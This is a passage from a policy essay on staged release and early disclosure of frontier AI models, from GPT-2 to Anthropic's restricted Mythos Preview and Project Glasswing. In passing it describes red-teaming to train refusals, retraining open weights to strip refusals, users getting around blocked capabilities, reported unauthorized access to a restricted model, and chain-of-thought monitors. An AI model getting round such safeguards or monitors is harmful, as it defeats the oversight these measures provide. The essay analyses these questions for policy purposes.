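It is more likely that GPT-2 was never very dangerous than that the caution worked, because the Brown version had been public for months and OpenAI still found no serious misuse. Many AI researchers had said from the start that the fears were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

OpenAI now partly agrees with them. In its 2025 statement, it cites GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and later led policy research at the company, objected strongly. According to Nolan, he said that none of the caution was based on that expectation, and that GPT-2's release was an early example of iterative deployment because OpenAI had shared what it learned at each step.

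The 2019 report supports Brundage. It warned of cheap disinformation, not a leap to human-level AI, and it describes using findings from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones. Brundage also worried that OpenAI's new account implied the company would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it held back a later model. A harmless result in 2019 doesn't justify that standard. The delay meant researchers and businesses waited some months for a better text generator, but OpenAI could never have recalled the weights of a dangerous model after releasing them.

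### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it tried to be careful about demonstrating the newest ones. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

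Anthropic would therefore release Claude once other companies caught up, even if Claude had not become safer. This makes some sense, since a model adds little danger if anyone can already use another one just as good. But if every cautious company follows this rule, the least cautious company determines how soon the others release their models.

Anthropic's delay also shows that a developer can learn about safety without releasing a model. The company said some of its methods work only on large models. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic could develop such methods in private, but without a release it probably would not have discovered the demand for dubious medical spam.

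Some people thought Anthropic had promised more than this. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying the company wanted to stay near the front of AI progress but not at the very front. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving staff and investors the impression that it would only release "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. These are second-hand accounts of private remarks, so they don't establish that Anthropic broke a promise, but they show that outsiders can't rely much on a policy that a company hasn't clearly written down.

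OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. While Bill Gates and Microsoft were seeing demonstrations, outside experts tried to get harmful answers from the model, and OpenAI trained it further to refuse requests for them. The company also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competitors.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content the company doesn't allow. For every 100 such requests that GPT-3.5 answered, GPT-4 would answer about 18. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much the extra months contributed, because the two models differed in many other ways. A better comparison would give the same requests to the August and launch versions of GPT-4.

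During GPT-2's delay, OpenAI mostly studied how people and detectors responded to the finished model, while during GPT-4's delay it changed the model's behaviour. Only changing the behaviour makes the model itself safer, and the change lasts best when the developer keeps the weights, since anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

### Does every new model need stages?

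Many new models are only slightly better than those people can already use. An attacker gains little from such a model, so releasing it in stages may only cause delay. A developer can also protect the public in other ways, such as thorough testing, strong safeguards and monitoring for misuse. A developer that did all of this well might not need a cautious first stage, even for a fairly capable model.

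This objection is reasonable for routine updates but less convincing as a general rule, because it assumes developers do the rest well. When outside testers get a week with a model, as several did between 2024 and 2026, the developer can't be very sure what it has missed. A small improvement can also take a model past a dangerous threshold.

The answer also depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. A company that keeps them private can release a limited version first and add features later. For example, it might not let customers retrain the model at first, or might limit how many requests they can send, which makes it harder to run the model inside software that carries out long tasks automatically. If it publishes the weights, users can retrain the model and build such software from the first day, so the developer has to consider what the model could do after these changes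 as well as what it does at launch.

Plans to publish the weights later can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. That was far too little time for serious research into the system's effects on society, which usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

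### Larger steps

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan in 2025 that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced by OpenAI's argument that each system would have much the same impact as the last. At least one test supports his doubt. GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor on the games in ARC-AGI-3, even when both used the same standard software. Skill at small games doesn't measure danger, but a jump that large suggests that experience with one model can be a poor guide to the next.

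Companies are restricting more of their strongest models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, names GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples in *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), its notice about a TIME article. The main concern is that the same abilities can help both legitimate users and attackers, especially in cybersecurity and biology.

A developer can still break a large step into smaller ones. It can release a weaker version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or block the most dangerous uses for most customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable. The public then gets some experience with the new model before anyone has to decide whether to release the riskiest capabilities. Blocking uses is less reliable, because the model still has its full abilities and users may find a way to reach them.

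This makes the first small group of users more important than it was in 2019. A developer has years of relevant experience to draw on when each model is much like the last, but after a large jump between models it has to learn much more from the first group. It should therefore give that group more time with the model and be more willing to change or cancel the wider release.

OpenAI has long accepted that gradual release might not be enough. In 2023 it said that AI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Its *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would help the world slow the development of the most advanced AI "when needed", so that safety work and society can keep up. Even if one company releases its models gradually, people will have little time to adapt if a rival releases a much stronger model all at once.

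## Does early disclosure speed up competitors?

A company that shows what its newest model can do may speed up its competitors in three ways. Competitors may learn that something they doubted is possible, and assign staff and chips to it. They may learn how the company did it, which saves them much of the work of finding a method. Or they may learn nothing useful but hurry anyway, because their customers and investors have seen what a rival can do.

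Keeping technical details secret protects only the methods. A public demonstration still shows rivals that the result is possible, and they may feel they have to match it.

### Learning that something is possible

OpenAI revealed fairly little about how it made o1. Its launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), showed that the model's scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. But OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks after the launch post, and in January 2025 it published the weights of a stronger model and a paper on its method. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

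OpenAI kept its method mostly secret but still had a close competitor, DeepSeek, within months. It probably helped DeepSeek a great deal to know that the approach worked and that more computing power made it work better. However, DeepSeek had published research on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, well before o1 came out, so it may have been heading the same way, and it is unknown how many months o1's release saved it.

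Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that the Navier–Stokes problem "was going to fall", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He also praised OpenAI's "good taste" in mathematics. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent almost a year on related problems about how fluids move, so OpenAI's work may have encouraged them more than it prompted them to start.

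Information can also spread before any announcement. Willison recounts that Alpöge and Buckmaster had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026 and then heard that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". They contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the proof after learning about the pair's method, and OpenAI denied it.

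If Buckmaster is right, a rumour gave OpenAI part of the method before the pair had published it, whereas OpenAI's account implies that the two teams reached a similar approach independently. Both accounts suggest that secrecy helps a company less than it might hope, because its secrets may leak and its rivals may have the same ideas. The pair rushed to publish their own results. Understanding AI reports that in November they announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

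### Did OpenAI's October results help Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis?

OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, the day it released the 722 manuscripts. Alpöge's note on the Riemann proof includes a timeline, which he says Claude compiled. According to a Freedom Bunker article, the timeline runs from the "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to "GRH", the generalised Riemann hypothesis, on 16 November. The article doesn't connect the first entry with OpenAI, but Mowshowitz identifies it as an OpenAI announcement.

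The name refers to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. His proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge wrote that he started by combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was "already new and shocking", and guided Claude to a comparable situation in number theory. There, a long chain of transformations replaced the calculus, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

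The new and shocking idea probably came from OpenAI's work, given the date and name of the first entry. If so, OpenAI gave Alpöge part of a method as well as encouragement.

Anthropic was already working on the problem, though. Its August result about the zeta function came from asking a research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude raised the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that lie on the line the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2% (Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*). Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof, so the October idea looks more important. Alpöge had also wanted to solve the problem since at least 2014, when he told an interviewer that this was his dream (Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*). OpenAI's results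 probably sped up the proof, but he might have found another way without them, and nobody can tell how long that would have taken.

OpenAI's manuscripts also sped up Anthropic's mathematics. They contained new mathematical ideas but no instructions for training the model that wrote them, and Anthropic needed a very strong model of its own to use those ideas.

Still, the case shows a difficulty with disclosing proofs, since the written steps that let outsiders check a proof also let rivals learn from it. A company that publishes only a benchmark score reveals much less, but its readers have to trust it more.

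### What forecasters said about GPT-4

Before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to estimate how the launch would affect its competitors. The GPT-4 system card defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that companies racing each other will lower their safety standards, spread bad practices and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI asked forecasters with strong competition records how changing the launch's timing, publicity and commercial arrangements might affect concrete signs of acceleration.

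The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration. They also thought that publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would help.

OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not delay GPT-4's launch by another six. It did not publish the forecasters' numbers or the signs of acceleration it had asked about, so readers can't tell whether the extra delay would have slowed competitors by a few days or by most of a year. OpenAI described its method as experimental, and the forecasts can't be checked now because GPT-4 launched only once.

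OpenAI added that quiet publicity may not achieve much when a model gives people new abilities that they can easily try. It didn't name an example, but ChatGPT fits well. OpenAI introduced it in November 2022 as a research preview with little publicity, and it became famous within days because people shared what it wrote.

The forecasters were judging a public launch. A demonstration to 50 officials creates no new customers, so it should put less pressure on rivals, at least until it leaks to the press.

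More recently, competition has led AI companies to change their plans. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, recalls that in December 2025 Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. Both companies were responding to rivals' progress in general, and would probably have felt much the same pressure if nobody had ever given an early demonstration.

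### Why knowing a rival's position can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models mathematically how a race to build the first powerful AI could affect safety. Each of several competing teams has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winning team's AI causes a disaster is one minus the team's safety level, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

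A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose anything higher, the other team could win by dropping nearly all its precautions, and would prefer that to losing. The chance of disaster is therefore 70%. If the lead were 0.9, the chance would be 10%.

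Teams have less reason to cut corners when neither knows its position in the race. Dropping a precaution makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, but it changes who wins only if the race is close. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's equations, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capability 0 to 1 | Enmity 0.5, capability 0 to 1 | Enmity 1, capability 0 to 2 |
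|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In these examples, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither. But a real company knows roughly how good its own model is, so the bottom two rows are more relevant to disclosure. They show that learning a rival's position can make a close race more dangerous, since both teams know that a small cut in safety could decide it. It can also reduce the danger by reassuring a team that is far ahead.

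The result depends heavily on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that the winner takes everything, and that the teams can't make an agreement or check whether anyone is keeping it. The last assumption matters most here. Two teams with an enmity of 1 that know they are equally capable will drop all their precautions, making disaster certain. If they could enforce an agreement to take full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning safely. They would first need to know enough about each other to write the agreement and notice if someone broke it.

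Qi instead models two firms that choose when to release an AI model. Qi assumes that an AI model gets better and safer with longer development, but that the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. In Qi's example formulas, if an AI model reaches 63% of its highest possible quality in the first year and firms discount future profits by 10% a year, a single firm would wait about 2.4 years to release. Two competing firms would release after about nine months if the first to release got 60% of the market. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary and incomplete.

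So in theory, even a modest advantage from going first can drastically cut development time. The model also assumes that a better AI system is always safer. That may be true of a system that makes careless mistakes, but it's doubtful for one that is dangerous because it is so good at hacking.

Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period after a firm announces its model would lead firms to announce earlier, to keep their place in the queue, and to release worse models. This result depends on Qi's assumption that development stops at the announcement. OpenAI kept changing o3 for four months after previewing it, so the finding has little bearing on ordinary preview announcements. Qi's finding that voluntary commitments to delay can last if rivals can observe them and detect cheating is more useful to the case for disclosure.

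### Publishing a number that rivals can agree on

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies disclose a measurement of their models and use it to agree on limits. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, includes figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

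A language model divides text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse its sign, and average the results over the whole text. A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 100% would score 0.

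OpenAI tests its models on code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of their training. The percentages below are calculated from its scores and show the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw at this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
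| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (future models) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences add up over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 assigns a correct 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 does.

Pachocki thinks pre-training creates most of a model's abilities, and that later training mainly brings them out. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the one with a perplexity score of about 0.76. That model "started producing groundbreaking results", he wrote in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.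 A company may therefore be able to tell from perplexity that a new ability is coming, but not whether it will be writing proofs or carrying out cyberattacks.

This measure has the advantage that developers can estimate it in advance. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the final model's score on internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before paying to train a planned model, a company could therefore see that it would probably cross a limit.

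Pachocki wants developers to promise not to exceed an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down. He considers this urgent because AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal, and he doubts safety research will keep up.

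OpenAI's chief scientist gave no first limit or starting date for his proposal (Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, 2026). The proposal also leaves open exactly what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would check it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times Australia (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested basing the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They also said that the company's pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

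Pachocki concedes that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Publishing them probably does help competitors. They can see from the scores that pre-training improved sharply in 2026 and that large gains in mathematics came with it, so a company that had put most of its effort into reinforcement learning might now change its plans. They can't see how OpenAI got the improvement.

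### Would a perplexity limit work?

Perplexity doesn't measure much of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, including o1. A company that reached the limit could also keep making its models more powerful with reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to include other tests in any agreement, as Pachocki proposes.

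Scores from different companies are hard to compare too. If one company divides text into longer tokens than another, its model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average score can be worse even if it predicts the text equally well. A model will also score better if it was trained on a lot of code similar to the test data.

Microsoft got around this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because both companies split text into tokens the same way. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the error per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model splits the text. They would still need a shared test that nobody had trained on.

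The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Models also can't score below some unknown minimum, because no one can predict all code perfectly. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that minimum, even though each small gain may bring a larger jump in ability.

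A lower score doesn't always mean a more accurate model, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can score better if it is more confident. Suppose one model answers nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 60% confident, while another answers eight correctly and is always 85% confident. The second has the better log-perplexity, 0.51 against 0.55, because high confidence improves its score so much when it is right. This matters more when choosing between two similar models than when tracking a large change over several years.

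These objections make a strict limit on perplexity alone a bad idea, but the disclosure can still be useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. A METR colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thought limiting perplexity would be much better than limiting computing power alone, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Microsoft's reply is the best evidence so far that one company's disclosure can lead to another's. The evidence is modest, though, because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and its reported score was well below OpenAI's best, so the reply revealed little that could help a leading competitor.

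Anthropic's response would be more informative. A common limit would restrict the company with the best score first and give the others time to catch up. If OpenAI has the best score, the proposal would set it back more than its rivals, but if Anthropic does, OpenAI would be asking its main competitor to stop first. Outsiders can't tell which company is ahead because Anthropic hasn't published comparable scores. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish them, but thinks securities law may make this difficult until the quiet period after its share sale ends on 14 December.

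## Does limited access first give defenders a useful head start?

A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it. If the maintainers get the model first, they can find and repair the weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model. This is the main safety argument for limited access, but it holds only if the head start lasts longer than the repairs take.

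Neither the length of the head start nor the time needed for repairs is easy to measure. The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model, whether they download it, steal it or get around its safeguards. A repair is complete only when users have installed it, which can be long after a programmer has written it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time before a new AI ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She points out that training the best model costs more every year, but matching a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner therefore doubts that governments can keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists or criminals indefinitely, and wants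 society to use the buffer to adapt.

Helen Toner suggests that companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, and that researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. In *Helen Toner*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, she describes the buffer as starting when someone first demonstrates an ability. By that definition, a public announcement can help even defenders who never get access, because they can start preparing at once.

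Toner doesn't promise the buffer will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly improve the hacking ability of models people already have, or AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive at once.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected defenders access to the model. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that twelve partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, received it, along with more than forty others that maintain critical software. Two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had accidentally leaked a blog post about the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes its warning about coming models that can exploit weaknesses "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

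The partners searched their own software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

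In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

### Many more flaws found than fixed

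Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real (90.6%) and that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%). These are good results, but they cover only flaws the model had rated high or critical and can't be used to judge the other 16,817.

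The same day, Anthropic's public dashboard showed that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew that 97 of the flaws, about 6%, had been patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may not notice. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-written reports. Several asked Anthropic to slow down.

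By November the first reason no longer applied to the flaws reported in spring, but the number of recorded fixes was still small.

| Date | Suspected flaws | Reported to maintainers | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September 2026 | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | Unclear | 217 |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Both rely on Anthropic's ledger of its open-source findings. The November report count is unclear because the ledger seems to have a bug that inflates it. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, calls the results "a staggering failure".

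That judgement is too harsh on Glasswing as a whole. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also presents 217 as the project's total number of fixes, but Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. The ledger leaves out most of what partners repair in their own software. It also seems to miss some open-source repairs, because VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's 217 fixes.

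Open-source repair is still slow, though. Anthropic reported only 500 more flaws to maintainers between late May and early September, while thousands waited. In October it launched an opt-in scanning service for open-source projects, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have since ruled on 25 of 34 published reports. They found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. This is only one project, but it shows that a report can create a lot of work even when there is nothing serious to fix.

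Anthropic also aimed its money mostly at finding flaws. The Memo Daily newsletter *Mythos Found Your Bank's Flaws* puts the company's launch support at up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support towards fixing flaws.

Business customers made the fastest repairs that Anthropic reported, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, rather than Mythos Preview. Their own staff were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to look at it. Early access to a better model therefore helps most when the organisation also controls the code and can pay people to repair it.

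VulnCheck also found that the ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. It argues that the longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If that explains the increase, the number of fixes understates how safe users are, because other people repaired some of the flaws. But it would also mean that people can find the same flaws without Anthropic's help, and some of them may be attackers.

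### Schneier's objections

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought that holding Mythos Preview back was a responsible decision but that Anthropic had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge it. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay he and David Lie published on Schneier on Security, compared the launch announcement to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that its contractors usually agreed with the model's severity ratings, but it had not said how often the model flagged code that was fine. That rate matters because a model that produces thousands of false alarms still needs many experts to sort through them.

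Anthropic answered part of this in May with the 90.6% figure, but the false-alarm rate for findings the model rated as less serious is still unknown.

By June, Schneier was much less generous, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected to Anthropic asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic had already explained in its May update that it was withholding them because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. This is a good reason for hiding individual flaws for a few months, but not for hiding totals such as how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

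Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. In April he had noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. If he is right, limited access gave defenders almost no head start, because attackers could use the public models too.

The evidence is mostly against Schneier. Finding a known flaw again is easier than discovering it, because the researchers already know what to look for. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla's results also suggest a large improvement, although the two versions of Firefox may have had different numbers of flaws to find. As one of his readers pointed out, Schneier couldn't be sure that the model was no better unless he had the data he accused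 Anthropic of withholding.

### How long does the head start last?

The head start ends most clearly when an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can monitor or cut off someone who has downloaded it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put these models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier models. AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

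The two estimates overlap and use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap grew again in the autumn. They do suggest that attackers wait longer for cyber skills than for general AI progress, where Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months.

A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would end between early August and early November 2026. Open-weight models may take longer than that, because a large jump should take longer to match, and AISI considered Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

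Competitors' closed models can shorten the head start much more. AISI described GPT-5.5 as another of the largest jumps, and OpenAI released it to customers on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. Attackers would still have had to evade OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. But Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview.

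Unauthorized users can also get into the restricted model. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry*, an opinion article, mentions that a group on a private Discord channel reportedly gained access on launch day through one of Anthropic's vendors. This is thin evidence and doesn't establish that anyone used the model for an attack. But it suggests a risk in helping more defenders, since every new partner or vendor is another way in. Anthropic says new partners must meet its security requirements first.

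### A published fix can help attackers

Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Companies then have to install the patch, and their median time to do so for critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Together, these steps take about eight weeks, well within a six-month head start. But half of companies take longer than the median, and the estimate leaves out the weeks or months a flaw may wait before anyone checks and reports it.

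The time between a patch's release and its installation is especially dangerous, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the patch fixes, and attack people who haven't installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that researchers gave Mythos Preview patches too recent to be in its training data, and that it produced its first demonstration of an attack on Windows within 31 minutes. The model built eight working attacks from 21 Windows fixes, the slowest in under six hours, and eight more from 18 Firefox fixes.

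By October, an open-weight model could do some of this. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases. Firefox is open-source, so a fix can be visible in the public code before Mozilla ships it.

So for this kind of attack, defenders had lost at least some of their head start by October. They can still keep an advantage in finding unknown flaws, but each time they publish a fix, they have a shorter time to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. People without access to any special model can install updates faster and use protections that don't depend on a particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

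### What would be left after six months?

If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, a quarter are left after six months and an eighth after nine. Whether that makes a system safe depends on how many flaws it had at the start, because an attacker may need only one. The table uses an assumed 1% chance that an attacker finds each remaining flaw.

| Time since defenders got access | Share of flaws left | Chance of finding at least one, starting from 8 flaws | Chance of finding at least one, starting from 800 flaws |
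|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 7.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 months | 50% | 3.9% | 98% |
| 6 months | 25% | 2.0% | 87% |
| 9 months | 12.5% | 1.0% | 63% |

Six months of repairs cut the risk to the small system by about three quarters. The large system gets the same share of repairs but still has an 87% chance of a break-in. In practice, defenders would fix the worst flaws first and add other barriers, so the risk could be lower. But a count of fixed flaws can make a head start look more successful than it is.

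Open-source flaws have also been fixed much more slowly than they would be if the number unpatched halved every three months. On 22 May, 1,499 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were unpatched. By 8 September, its ledger had gained 105 fixes. Even if all 105 were for those 1,499 flaws, 93% remained unpatched after three and a half months. If the ledger missed half of the fixes, 86% remained unpatched. At either rate, most of the reported flaws would still be unpatched after a six-month head start.

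VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that the head start worked and defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model in April.

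### When should a company stage access?

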